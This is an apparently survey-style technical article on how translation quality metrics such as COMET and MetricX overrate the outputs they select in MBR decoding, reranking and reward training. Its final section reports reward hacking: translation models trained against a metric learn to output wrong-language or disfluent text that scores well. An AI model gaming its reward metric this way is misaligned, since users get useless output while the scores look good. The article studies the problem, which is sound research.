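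Some of that may be because COMET was trained with human references, whereas MBR decoding gives it random samples as pseudo-references, and these are often poor. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore repeated the selection with the two human translations in place of the pseudo-references. For the MQM version of COMET, F1 on numbers rose from 82.4 to 91.4 in German–English and from 77.1 to 86.0 in English–German, so poor pseudo-references explain a large part of its failure. For the 2020 version, F1 hardly changed.

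In this control with human references, both COMET versions are about as good as BLEU on numbers in translations into English. They are still clearly worse than BLEU and chrF++ on numbers and names in translations into German, and worse than chrF++ on names in translations into English.

### How much a wrong number costs

Counting errors in the selected translations does not show whether COMET penalises wrong numbers too little or rewards something else that appeared alongside them. To separate the two, Amrhein and Sennrich scored a human translation with the 2020 version of COMET against the 100 samples, made a single change to it and scored it again against the same samples. The fall in the average score measures how much COMET penalises that change.

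They added, deleted or substituted one digit in a number, or replaced the whole number. They made corresponding changes to names and, for comparison, to randomly chosen nouns. On average, changing a number lowered the score by 0.037, a name by 0.068 and a noun by 0.232.

Changing a letter in a noun usually produces an obvious misspelling, whereas changing a digit produces another valid number. Replacing the entire noun or number allows a fairer comparison, since the result is always a real word or number. Even then, a different number lowered the score by only 0.064 in translations into English and 0.040 in translations into German, compared with 0.320 and 0.347 for a different noun. Deleting a single letter from a noun lowered the score about three times as much as replacing an entire number.

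A second human translation scored almost the same as the first on average, but the two scores typically differed by 0.111 on a single sentence, with either one higher. An ordinary difference in wording between two human translators therefore moves the score about three times as far as a change to a number. A candidate with a wrong number, like candidate C in the example above, can easily make up the loss through wording that the metric scores higher.

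Poor samples, which differed from the human translation in many other ways, cannot be the main reason COMET was so insensitive to changed numbers. Amrhein and Sennrich tested this by using the two human translations as references and making the same changes to beam search output, which is close to how COMET is meant to be used. The average drop in score rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. Better references did make COMET more sensitive, but changing a noun still lowered the score more than five times as much as changing a number, compared with about six times before.

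The lexical metrics, BLEU and chrF++, both behave very differently from COMET. BLEU is more sensitive to changes in numbers and names than in nouns. chrF++ is about equally sensitive to changes in numbers and nouns. With the samples as references, it lost 1.32 points out of 100 for a change to a number and 1.41 for a change to a noun, although Amrhein and Sennrich describe both metrics in their main text as more sensitive to numbers and names. They explain the chrF++ result by noting that numbers are short, so changing one affects few runs of characters.

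### Retraining on the errors

If COMET misses wrong numbers and names only because they are rare in its training data, adding more of them should fix the problem. To test this, Amrhein and Sennrich took German-to-English and English-to-German system translations from WMT 2017 to 2019 that contained a number or a name, and damaged them with the same kinds of edit. They gave each damaged copy the original's human score, which is expressed in standard deviations, minus a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 of these synthetic examples to about 640,000 real ones and trained three models, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

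| Penalty in training | Cost of changing a number | Cost of changing a name | Cost of changing a noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original COMET) | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

The score drops are averages over both directions, with the samples as references. With the largest penalty, the drop for a changed number rose more than tenfold. On average, the retrained models' agreement with human rankings of systems in the WMT 2020 data stayed within 0.006 of the original's. But in translations into English, substituting one digit still lowered the score less (0.305) than substituting one letter in a noun (0.394). Increasing the synthetic share of the data beyond 10 percent made the balance worse again, which Amrhein and Sennrich attribute to the model seeing fewer correct examples for contrast.

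The improvement was much smaller when the retrained model was again used to select from the samples. F1 on numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 in German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 in English–German. F1 on names rose from 65.3 to 66.5 and from 54.2 to 60.5, respectively. So a tenfold increase in the measured penalty removed only some of the errors. Random edits to digits may not resemble the mistakes that a translation model makes, and a sample with a wrong number competes with samples that have other faults.

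Amrhein and Sennrich write that retrained COMET still cannot beat the lexical metrics, but their figures support this only for translations into German. The results for translations into English are mixed, with the retrained model beating chrF++ on numbers (92.7 to 91.2) and BLEU on names (66.5 to 65.1). The experiment shows that one straightforward attempt at retraining reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

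Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that the cause lies in XLM-R, COMET's pretrained language model. If XLM-R represents different numbers in almost the same way, a short period of further training may not be enough for COMET to learn to distinguish them. This explanation fits the way COMET averages word vectors before scoring, but the experiment did not examine the model's internal representations. Amrhein and Sennrich also leave open the possibility that the human raters did not penalize wrong numbers.

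### Reranking without the other candidates

QE reranking drops the pseudo-references, so a pool of 100 needs only 100 scores. But this also removes a safeguard. Suppose the pool contains a fluent sentence unrelated to the source. To be selected in MBR decoding, the sentence would have to score well against nearly all the other samples, most of which are at least attempts to translate the source. In QE reranking, a single mistakenly high score is enough for it to be selected.

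In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods on English–German news. They sampled 1,000 translations per sentence and chose one by MBR decoding with BLEURT or by reranking with one of two versions of COMET-QE, the variant of COMET that needs no reference. Three professional translators then rated each output from 0 to 6 while seeing the whole document.

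| Translation | COMET-QE (2020) | COMET-QE (2021) | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human translation | 39.7 | 11.4 | not rated |
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 43.4 | 10.8 | 4.67 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE (2020) | 60.6 | 11.9 | 4.05 |
| Reranking with COMET-QE (2021) | 43.5 | 12.8 | 3.44 |

Each version of COMET-QE scored its own selections higher than a professional human translation, yet the raters rated both sets of selections below plain beam search output. Freitag and colleagues read the reranked translations and found crucial errors, including some sentences unrelated to the source. They suggest this is partly because the pool contains some very bad random samples. But a bad pool cannot explain why COMET-QE scored its selections so far above the beam search output that the raters preferred.

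Independent evidence supports comparison with the other candidates as a safeguard. Müller and Sennrich added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data of their translation models. When about 10 percent of the training examples were copies, beam search returned a copy for about half of the test sentences, while MBR decoding did so for fewer than 10 percent. They found the same pattern with hallucinations (fluent translations unrelated to the source), which received low average scores because they resembled few other samples. The utility metric was chrF, which measures character n-gram overlap and so can detect that two sentences have little in common without modeling their meaning.

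The safeguard fails if the pool as a whole is poor. Freitag and colleagues repeated their MBR experiment with a translation model about a quarter of the size. Against a real human reference, BLEURT scored the selected translations slightly above the small model's beam search output (70.5 to 69.7), but the human rating fell from 4.31 to 3.55. With the larger model, the same procedure had raised the human rating. The pool alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large, because BLEURT scored the worse translations higher even with a human reference.

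But QE reranking can lower human ratings even when the candidates are better. Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022), in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, reranked up to 200 candidates with COMET-QE. For their two large models, they sampled only from the most probable words at each step, which keeps out the strangest translations. Compared with beam search, reranking raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating on all four test sets, although on one of them the rating fell by only 0.01 on a five-point scale.

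For the large models, they also collected MQM annotations. Major errors rose from 139 to 204 in English–German. In English–Russian, major errors rose only from 239 to 254, but critical errors, which are more severe, rose from 49 to 80. Because COMET and COMET-QE are closely related, COMET was a poor measure of the quality of the outputs COMET-QE had selected.

MBR decoding with COMET did better in the same study, but not consistently. On a version of MQM in which higher is better, it scored 83.7 against 79.8 for beam search in English–Russian, but 94.4 against 95.7 in English–German. The best results in the MQM study came from methods that combined several QE metrics with the translation model's own probability, used either alone or as a first stage before MBR decoding. Combining metrics makes a candidate less likely to be selected because of one metric's mistake, unless all the metrics make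 the same mistake.

### Searching a reference-free metric directly

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, argue that the problem with QE metrics goes beyond reranking. Like a translation model, a QE metric takes a source and scores each possible translation. It therefore defines its own translation system, which outputs whatever the metric scores highest, and no other system can beat it on that metric. A reference-based metric does not define such a system at test time, because the reference is missing. MBR decoding can only approximate the score that a reference-based metric will later give, whereas a search against a QE metric can maximise the exact score.

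The search is easy for some metrics. Prism-src scores a translation by its average log-probability under a multilingual translation model, so beam search with that model finds translations that score close to the maximum. Deutsch and colleagues give the example of a German sentence about someone who is not ill but has "einen mächtigen Kater". *Kater* can mean a tomcat or a hangover. The search produced a translation in which the man has "only one powerful cat", which scored −0.4, while the human translation, in which he has a hangover, scored −1.6. The literal translation scores higher because it is more probable under the metric's underlying model.

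COMET-QE does not allow this kind of direct search, so they reranked the output of a strong translation model instead. For German–English, the reranked output scored 0.478 on COMET-QE, compared with 0.347 for the best system submitted to WMT 2019. For QuestEval, a summarisation metric, they built summaries by repeatedly adding the sentence from the document that raised the score most. On one of two datasets, these summaries were among the worst by ROUGE-2, a lexical metric.

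The evidence that these high-scoring outputs are bad is weaker than in the two studies with human raters. Deutsch and colleagues had no new human ratings and relied on reference-based metrics, which often rated the outputs average or worse. A literal comparison with a reference could undervalue a good but unusual translation, although the cat example is clearly bad.

Their next experiment tested what a QE metric measures when no one is searching for outputs it scores highly. They used the highest-scoring translations they had found as pseudo-references and measured how similar each WMT system's output was to them. Across systems, this similarity had an average correlation of 0.95 with the Prism-src score and 0.92 with the COMET-QE score. Ranking systems with either metric is therefore roughly the same as ranking them by their similarity to the highest-scoring translations found for that metric.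 Either metric may give a system a lower score for improving on those translations.

It is less clear how much this harms ordinary rankings. Deutsch and colleagues acknowledge that Agrawal, Foster and others found no evidence in 2021 that Prism-src overrates systems for resembling its own output. However, Prism-src scored the German–English human translations below all but one of the systems, which is hard to reconcile with the quality of those translations. COMET-QE showed less of this bias, perhaps because it learned from human ratings.

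### What selection from a pool can establish

When a metric selects a bad output, researchers can check the rejected samples for a better one. The bad output also contains a mistake that a real translation model made, and researchers can then use controlled edits to test whether the metric penalises that kind of mistake too little.

A result that shows no errors is harder to interpret. If a model makes some error once in 1,000 samples, only about 10 percent of pools of 100 samples will contain it, and a metric that can't detect the error will select it even less often. MBR decoding may also reject a candidate with the error because that candidate differs from the others in unrelated ways. As translation models improve, their pools will contain fewer wrong numbers, so the same metric will appear more reliable.

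For the same reason, each error rate applies only to a particular pairing of metric and generator. Amrhein and Sennrich found a 7.2 percent error rate for numbers using the 2020 version of COMET and a translation model that, as they say, was not state of the art even then. That rate cannot be assumed to hold for COMET-22, MetricX-25, or other languages. Each new metric needs its own run, preferably with samples from both a current system and a weaker one.

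Reading the outputs can also reveal errors that nobody goes on to count. Amrhein and Sennrich found nonsensical German compound nouns and translations that reversed the meaning of the source, but the F1 scores they report don't measure how often COMET selects either.

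## How much metrics overrate the translations they select

Counting wrong numbers measures only one kind of error. A broader test selects translations with one metric, then compares how much that metric's score improves with how much other metrics' scores or human ratings improve. Kovacs and colleagues ran this test on Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model. They sampled 128 translations of each source text, selected among them with many metrics in turn, and scored each set of selections with all the other metrics.

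Selecting translations with MetricX improved their average MetricX score from 1.58 to 0.656, but their BLEURT score, where higher is better, fell slightly from 77.3 to 76.6. MetricX predicts an error score on the MQM scale, where lower is better, so the MetricX result alone would suggest that more than half of the errors had disappeared. Both metrics were trained on human ratings, and at least one of them must be wrong about these translations.

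Kovacs and colleagues then collected MQM ratings for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. Selecting with a single metric did not beat greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step. Only one rater marked each translation, so noise could have hidden a small gain. But a gain as large as the one in MetricX's own score would be hard to miss in 2,400 segments.

### How far the metrics disagree

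*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls the general problem metric interference. It occurs whenever a metric influences the outputs that it, or a related metric, later evaluates. The influence can be direct, as in MBR decoding, or indirect, as when developers use a metric to choose a model's training data.

For the direct case, they sampled 20 translations per sentence from Tower-v2-7B, a language model built for translation, and excluded any token with a probability below 2 percent. They then ran MBR decoding with four utility metrics. These are the English–Chinese results for three of them (lower is better for MetricX only):

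| Decoding | chrF | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | MetricX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 43.23 | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 1.40 |
| MBR with chrF | 43.45 | 87.15 | 72.78 | 81.16 | 1.42 |
| MBR with COMET | 39.75 | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 1.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 38.91 | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 1.29 |

Each metric gives its highest score to its own selections. The COMET score rises by 1.16 points when COMET selects the translations. Pombal and colleagues cite an earlier calibration showing that a difference of more than one COMET point normally means people will prefer the higher-scoring system over 90 percent of the time, but they warn that this probability is too high when COMET selected the translations. In the table, chrF falls by 3.48 points and BLEURT by 0.34, while CometKiwi and MetricX improve, so the result of the evaluation depends on which metric is used.

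The conflict between COMET and BLEURT appeared in only one of the four directions that Pombal and colleagues tested. In the other three (English–German, German–English and Chinese–English), selecting translations with either metric raised the other's score, and only the lexical metrics' scores fell.

Enlarging the pool from 20 to 50 candidates did not worsen the disagreement. Selecting with COMET raised COMET further, to 88.72, while chrF recovered to 40.35 and BLEURT to 72.88, almost its greedy value. More candidates also mean more pseudo-references, which may make the selection more reliable. The range from 20 to 50 is too small to show what happens with 1,000 candidates.

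Averages like these could come from a small change in every sentence or a large change in some. To find out which, Pombal and colleagues compared COMET and chrF sentence by sentence. They started with an improvement that no metric had influenced, replacing the 7-billion-parameter Tower model with the 70-billion-parameter one and decoding both greedily. COMET and chrF agreed on the direction of change for more than 70 percent of sentences. When the improvement came from selecting translations with COMET, they agreed on about 63 percent. COMET rose and chrF fell on about 33 percent, leaving about 4 percent for all other outcomes. Selecting with COMET therefore increased total disagreement only a little, but in almost all of the disagreements COMET was now the metric that rose.

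Language models used as judges also overrate the translations they select. Pombal and colleagues also ran MBR decoding for Chinese–English with Prometheus 2 and InstructScore, two language models fine-tuned to evaluate text. Selecting with Prometheus raised its own score from 3.54 to 4.06 but lowered COMET from 81.58 to 80.78 and chrF from 49.80 to 46.99. Selecting with InstructScore raised its own score from −6.07 to −4.86 and also lowered COMET and chrF. Each judge scored the other's selections slightly higher than greedy output, so selecting with one and checking with the other would have shown a small improvement.

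The bias is much less clear when a metric selects a model's training data rather than its translations. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small language model, on 80,000 sentence pairs taken from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by the highest score on one of three QE metrics. They conclude that a model scores better on the metric that selected its training data. This held for all three metrics in English–Chinese. In the other three directions, the model trained on data selected by CometKiwi scored best on all three. For German–English, the model trained on data selected by the QE version of MetricX even scored worse on that metric than the model trained on random data (7.34 against 5.94, where lower is better). A metric that selects training data has no control over what the model later writes, so a weaker bias is not surprising.

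### Why a related metric is a poor judge

A common precaution is to select with one metric and evaluate with another. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes. In the quality-plus-error model, the selecting metric's score is $S = Q + E$. Let the second metric's score be $S' = Q + E'$, with errors of the same spread, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between $E$ and $E'$. The candidate that wins on $S$ then has an expected second score of

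$$\mathbb{E}[S'_{\text{win}}] = \mathbb{E}[Q_{\text{win}}] + \rho\,\mathbb{E}[E_{\text{win}}].$$

The second metric thus removes only the part of the error that the two metrics do not share. In a pool of 100 candidates with $\sigma_Q = 0.5$ and $\sigma_E = 1$, the winner's expected quality is 0.56 and its expected error is 2.24. If $\rho = 0.5$, the expected gain on the second metric is 1.68, three times the real gain. If $\rho = 0$, it equals the real gain. If $\rho = -0.25$, it is zero, even though quality has improved.

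Lexical metrics may underrate the translations that neural metrics select, since they undervalue good translations that are worded differently from the reference. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge this possible bias and say they have not separated it from real losses in quality. The fall in chrF is therefore weak evidence that the selected translations are worse.

It would be convenient to estimate $\rho$ from how closely two metrics agree on ordinary translations, but their agreement also reflects the quality that both of them measure. In the model, the correlation between the two scores is

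$$\frac{\sigma_Q^2 + \rho\,\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}.$$

This equals 0.6 when $\sigma_Q = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and also when $\sigma_Q = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$. The gain measured by the second metric is three times the real gain in the first case, but only 20 percent larger in the second case.

The data from Pombal and colleagues show the same difficulty. On English–Chinese translations of the same source, COMET's correlation with BLEURT (0.75) is not much higher than its correlation with chrF (0.67). Yet selecting English–German translations with COMET raised BLEURT from 71.87 to 72.86 and lowered chrF from 68.19 to 66.94. They also found that selecting with BLEURT distorts the relation between COMET and chrF in the same direction as selecting with COMET, but less strongly. Using human ratings as the standard, Kovacs and colleagues similarly found that neural metrics overrate translations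 selected with other neural metrics as well as those selected with the same metric.

### When people prefer the selected translations

People's preference for the output of MBR decoding and similar methods over that of ordinary decoding is less consistent than Pombal and colleagues say. The ratings that Kovacs and colleagues collected do not fit the pattern, and the earlier results also vary. The largest gains come from a later study of reranking, *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (Tan, Mitani and colleagues, 2025), which sampled up to 1,024 translations per sentence from Qwen2.5 language models of five sizes and kept the one that CometKiwi scored highest. Four bilingual annotators then marked errors and gave overall scores to English–Japanese translations of 50 segments for each model size.

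| Study | Translation model | Selection | Baseline | Human rating, baseline to selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag, Grangier and colleagues | English–German | MBR with BLEURT | Beam search | 4.47 to 4.67 (of 6) |
| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* | Large, English–German | MBR with COMET | Beam search | 4.28 to 4.27 (of 5) |
| | Large, English–Russian | MBR with COMET | Beam search | 3.62 to 3.66 |
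| | Small, English–German | MBR with COMET | Beam search | 3.68 to 3.79 |
| | Small, English–French | MBR with COMET | Beam search | 3.92 to 4.05 |
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | Reranking with CometKiwi | One random sample | 45.7 to 62.2 (of 100) |
| | Qwen2.5 72B | Reranking with CometKiwi | One random sample | 69.4 to 74.6 |

Different baselines explain part of the contrast. Tan and colleagues compared the best of 1,024 samples with a single random sample, whereas the other studies, including Kovacs and colleagues, used beam search or greedy decoding as the baseline. A random sample is usually worse than the output of either method. Greedy decoding, which uses no metric, might therefore have produced some of the 16.5 points that the 3-billion-parameter model gained. Tan and colleagues did not have greedy output rated, so their data cannot show how much.

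The strength of the translation model also matters. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, MBR decoding with COMET was rated significantly better than beam search for both small models, each trained on little more than 200,000 sentence pairs, but for neither of the large ones. COMET rose in all four cases, including from 0.580 to 0.636 for the large English–German model, whose human rating did not change. In the Japanese ratings, the gains for the five Qwen models, from smallest to largest, were 16.5, 22.8, 9.6, 5.9 and 5.2 points. The quality-plus-error model predicts this pattern if stronger generators produce candidates that are more alike in quality. Gemini 1.0 Pro would then be a hard case for any single metric.

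MBR decoding does not always help a weak model, though. It sharply lowered the human rating of translations from Freitag, Grangier and colleagues' smaller model. They sampled candidates without restriction, while the later study took its small models' candidates from beam search, which produces fewer very bad translations. A weaker model leaves more room for improvement, but the metric must also give its worst outputs low scores.

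Differences between the metrics are a less convincing explanation. MetricX is newer than the versions of BLEURT and COMET in the earlier studies, so if metrics had improved, Kovacs and colleagues should have had better results. The type of metric may still matter, since reranking with the older COMET-QE lowered human ratings where MBR decoding with COMET did not.

The studies also used different raters, from professional translators who gave each sentence one score to MQM annotators who marked individual errors. Only *Quality-Aware Decoding* allows a direct comparison, because it had its large models' outputs rated both ways. Under both schemes, MBR decoding scored slightly below beam search for English–German and slightly above it for English–Russian, but none of the four differences was significant, and neither scheme was precise enough to detect a small effect.

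Small samples are another reason to be cautious about the Japanese ratings. The annotators scored random samples from the 7-billion-parameter model slightly below those from the 3-billion-parameter model (44.7 against 45.7), and scored the 72-billion-parameter model's selected translations above the human reference (74.6 against 73.5). Tan and colleagues also write that small models with 1,024 candidates consistently beat larger models with one candidate. Their figures only partly support this, because the 3-billion-parameter model's selected translations scored below single samples from the two largest models.

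Human ratings exist only for 1 and 1,024 candidates, so they can't be used to tell whether going beyond 8 candidates helped. Automatic metrics give mixed results. For English–Chinese translations by the 72-billion-parameter model, xCOMET, a metric from the same family as CometKiwi, rose by 2.1 points from 1 candidate to 8 and by another 1.4 points from 8 to 1,024. ReMedy, a metric trained on pairs of better and worse translations, rose by 0.63 and then by only 0.08. BLEU rose from 40.6 to 40.9 and then fell back to 40.6. Much of the later rise in xCOMET could come from errors that it shares with CometKiwi.

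### The 2024 shared task

A biased metric can also affect a public ranking. At WMT 2024, the company Unbabel entered a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR decoding with COMET. According to Pombal and colleagues, some of whom had helped build the system, it ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human ratings. The organisers' preliminary ranking combined MetricX and CometKiwi, not COMET, so keeping the utility metric out of the evaluation did not prevent the problem. The next year, the organisers added a warning about such systems to their preliminary ranking.

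The human ratings did not contradict the metrics everywhere. Pombal and colleagues measured agreement with soft pairwise accuracy, which for each pair of systems is

$$1 - |p^h - p^m|$$

where $p^h$ and $p^m$ are the p-values for the hypothesis that one system is better than the other according to humans and the metric, respectively. It is near 1 if both rank the pair in the same order with equal certainty, and near 0 if they are certain of opposite orders.

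They reported this measure separately for comparisons of Tower with three strong language models: GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, where available, Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 8 of the 11 language pairs, COMET, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX have exactly the same value. The most likely reason is that all four score Tower higher with near-total statistical certainty, in which case the value depends only on the human ratings.

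| Direction | The four neural metrics | chrF |
|---|---|---|
| English–Czech | 0.996 | 0.019 |
| English–Russian | 0.985 | 0.036 |
| English–Chinese | 0.790 | 0.288 |
| English–Spanish | 0.584 | 0.416 |
| English–Japanese | 0.301 | 0.699 |

If this reading is right, the raters agreed with the neural metrics that Tower was better in Czech and Russian, were divided in Spanish, and leaned towards its competitors in Japanese. The chrF column shows nearly the opposite pattern, as it would if chrF had ranked Tower lower in every direction. Neither type of metric reflected how the raters' preferences changed between languages. A lexical metric is therefore not an unbiased check on a system that selects its translations with a neural metric.

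These rankings cannot show how much of Tower's advantage came from MBR decoding, because the organisers' raters did not evaluate its greedy output. Pombal and colleagues tried to isolate the effect using individual English–Chinese translations. They subtracted the scores of four systems that had not used COMET from those of Tower and of GPT-4, which humans rated best in that direction. When they plotted the differences in COMET against the differences in human score, they found the same sort of distortion for Tower as they had found between COMET and chrF. However, GPT-4 differs from Tower in more than its decoding, and Tower's developers had also used metrics to filter its training data. The comparison therefore supports the claim that COMET overrates Tower but does not establish that MBR decoding is the only cause.

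### Correcting the score afterwards

Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MINTADJUST, which requires no human ratings. It replaces the inflated COMET score of a translation with the COMET score that its other metric scores would normally lead one to expect. The procedure is as follows:

1. Collect translations from a system that did not use COMET to select its outputs. In the main experiment this is Tower with greedy decoding.
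2. Score them with COMET and with chrF, CometKiwi, xCOMET and MetricX.
3. Train a random forest, a model that averages many small decision trees, to predict the COMET score from the other four.
4. Apply the trained model to the translations of every system in the evaluation, and use its predictions in place of their COMET scores.

If COMET overrates a selected translation but the other four metrics do not, the prediction falls back to an ordinary level and the overrating disappears. If the other metrics overrate it too, the prediction is also too high. Pombal and colleagues recognise this and use a varied set of metrics to reduce the error.

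MINTADJUST improves only slightly on uncorrected COMET in the main experiment. Over all comparisons that involve Tower, soft pairwise accuracy is 0.8278 with MINTADJUST and 0.8277 without it. Over the comparisons with the three strong language models, it is 0.685 with MINTADJUST and 0.678 without it, and accuracy on individual translations is 0.455 and 0.446. In 6 of the 11 language pairs, the correction leaves the system-level result for these strong competitors unchanged to four decimal places. The largest improvement is for Japanese–Chinese, from 0.218 to 0.266, but the corrected scores there are still far from the human ones. Three of the correction's four inputs are neural metrics that also rank Tower highly, so they provided little evidence that COMET overrates Tower.

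Other versions did better. Using only reference-based metrics as inputs, and training on the translations of all the other systems, raised the overall accuracy to 0.866. Using only QE metrics gave 0.820, slightly worse than COMET without any correction. Pombal and colleagues tried 18 combinations of inputs and training systems on the same test data, so the best combination probably scored well partly by luck, as the highest-scoring candidate in a pool does. Its advantage needs testing on another year's systems.

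The experiment also casts doubt on the usual advice to evaluate translations with a different metric from the one that selected them. COMET had selected these translations, but xCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi each had an overall accuracy of about 0.82, slightly below COMET's.

### Selecting with several metrics

MINTADJUST corrects the translations' scores without changing the translations. Kovacs and colleagues instead changed how translations are selected. Their ensemble ranks the 128 candidates separately by each metric, averages each candidate's ranks, and selects the one with the best average. Using ranks avoids having to put MetricX error scores and BLEURT scores on the same scale. In the human evaluation, this ensemble beat greedy decoding, whereas selection with a single metric did not.

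The quality-plus-error model shows why this helps and where it stops helping. If we average $K$ metrics whose errors all have standard deviation $\sigma_E$ and correlation $\rho$ with each other, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma_E^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right).$$

In the example above, a single metric selects a translation with an expected quality of 0.56. Five metrics with independent errors would raise this to 0.93, but five whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 would raise it only to 0.68. At that correlation, adding more metrics cannot reduce the error variance below half its original value. Adding a metric that works differently is therefore better than adding another one trained on the same ratings.

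*Quality-Aware Decoding* provides independent support for combining metrics. It combined QE metrics with model probability, using the weights that gave the highest COMET score on separate validation data. Shortlisting candidates with this combination before MBR decoding with COMET significantly improved the human rating on three of the four test sets, whereas MBR decoding alone did so on two. COMET still influenced both steps, so a large rise in COMET remained a poor guide to the size of the improvement. On the English–German news test, this method raised COMET from 0.580 to 0.642 but the human rating only from 4.28 to 4.30.

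Selecting translations with an ensemble of metrics also makes automatic evaluation harder. If the ensemble includes all the good metrics, none is left to provide even a partly independent check.

### From a gap in scores to a particular error

When a metric's score rises sharply for the translations it selects but raters find no improvement, the metric is overrating those translations, and the size of the error can be measured. This matters to anyone who uses the score to compare systems. But the measured error is an average over all the sentences, so failing to penalize wrong numbers in a few sentences can produce the same average as slightly overvaluing a certain style in all of them.

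Translations can get similar human ratings but contain different kinds of errors. In the English–German part of *Quality-Aware Decoding*, translations selected with the weighted combination of QE metrics had an MQM score of 96.2, close to the 95.7 of beam search. The annotators also recorded the category of each error, and they found far fewer pronouns and verb forms in the wrong register (degree of formality) in the selected translations, but more wrongly chosen words.

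When two metrics disagree and nobody has rated the translations, it is unclear which metric is wrong. In Tan and colleagues' study, neural metric scores for the six pairs of widely used languages kept rising up to 1,024 candidates, while BLEU and chrF++ peaked at around 16 to 32 candidates and then fell slightly. Annotators checked only English–Japanese, where they preferred the selected translations. For English–Icelandic, the neural scores also kept rising, but chrF++ fell substantially for every model except the largest, and in this case chrF++ was right.

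Tan and colleagues found the reason by reading the selected translations. The models wrote poor Icelandic, and some of their samples switched into other languages, especially Chinese. In one example, about prison oversight, the translation selected from 16 candidates was garbled Icelandic with a CometKiwi score of 0.36. The one selected from 256 scored 0.41 and contained a passage in Chinese. The one selected from 1,024 scored 0.80 and was almost entirely in Chinese.

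CometKiwi's input does not specify the target language. The Chinese text conveys most of the English source and the broken Icelandic conveys almost none of it, so the high score is understandable, though the output is useless to an Icelandic reader. This does not explain why scores from the reference-based neural metrics also rose, since those metrics had a correct Icelandic translation for comparison.

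## Training a generator against a metric

Choosing the best of 1,024 samples was enough to find a Chinese text that CometKiwi scored highly as a translation into Icelandic. Training a translation model against a metric can make such rare outputs common, because training changes how probable each output is. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to translate, using MetricX-24 without references as the only reward. The share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67 to 92.43 percent.

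### How minimum risk training works

Translation models normally learn by maximum likelihood. Training raises the probability of each word of a human translation, given the source and the words before it, and no metric is involved. Minimum risk training (MRT) adds a second stage that minimises the risk

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\in D}\ \sum_{\hat{y}\in Y(x)} P(\hat{y}\mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat{y},y)$$

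where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D$ is the training data, $Y(x)$ is the set of possible translations of $x$, and $\Delta$ is a loss that is larger for worse translations. If $\Delta$ is the negative of a metric's score, minimising the risk means maximising the expected score of the model's own outputs.

Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so a small set of candidates stands in for $Y(x)$, and their probabilities are usually rescaled to add up to one. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for candidate $i$, $q_i$ the rescaled probability and $M_i$ the metric's score. The expected score is then $\bar{M} = \sum_i q_i M_i$, and

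$$\frac{\partial \bar{M}}{\partial \log p_i} = q_i\,(M_i - \bar{M}).$$

Training makes a candidate more probable if it scores above the current average and less probable if it scores below. The formula does not depend on whether the candidate is a translation of the source. Because the update is proportional to $q_i$, a rare candidate that scores above average rises in probability slowly at first and faster as it becomes common.

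After each update the model generates new candidates, so the gains accumulate. Consider an idealised procedure in which a model generates 8 candidates for each source, keeps the highest-scoring one, and learns to produce exactly the distribution of these selected candidates. Repeating this $t$ times has the same effect as choosing the best of $8^t$ outputs of the original model. Suppose one output in 1,000 contains an error that always makes the metric score it above all other outputs.

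| Rounds of training | Equivalent pool size | Outputs with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 6.2% |
| 3 | 512 | 40% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 98% |

Ten rounds would match a pool of about a billion candidates. Real training is slower, since one round of fine-tuning moves a model only part of the way towards the highest-scoring candidates. Training also has an advantage over a pool of any size, because the model uses the same weights for every source. If some text scores well whatever the source, every training sentence pushes the model towards it.

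However, training can reinforce only what the model already generates. It will miss a high-scoring string if every route to it passes through strings that score worse.

### BLEURT as a reward

Researchers first trained translation models in this way on lexical metrics. Gehrmann recounts that the models learned to produce disfluent text that raised the score, and that the problem was much less severe with metrics that measure meaning. Researchers then tried BLEURT, among other metrics, as a reward.

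Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, asked whether training on BLEURT would improve translations or merely teach the model to exploit the metric with meaningless text. They fine-tuned four models that translate into English. For each source they generated ten candidates by beam search and used only the one that BLEURT scored highest, $y^{+}$, and the one it scored lowest, $y^{-}$, in the loss

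$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ m - s(y^{+}) + s(y^{-})\right)$$

where $s$ is the translation model's own score and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the model prefers $y^{+}$ by at least $m$. MRT would have needed gradients for all ten candidates, which takes much more memory when the translation model and the metric are both large networks.

| Translation into English from | BLEURT, before and after | BLEU, before and after |
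|---|---|---|
| German | 0.167 to 0.195 | 30.21 to 28.94 |
| Romanian | 0.069 to 0.077 | 34.11 to 34.17 |
| Russian | 0.086 to 0.155 | 34.20 to 33.07 |
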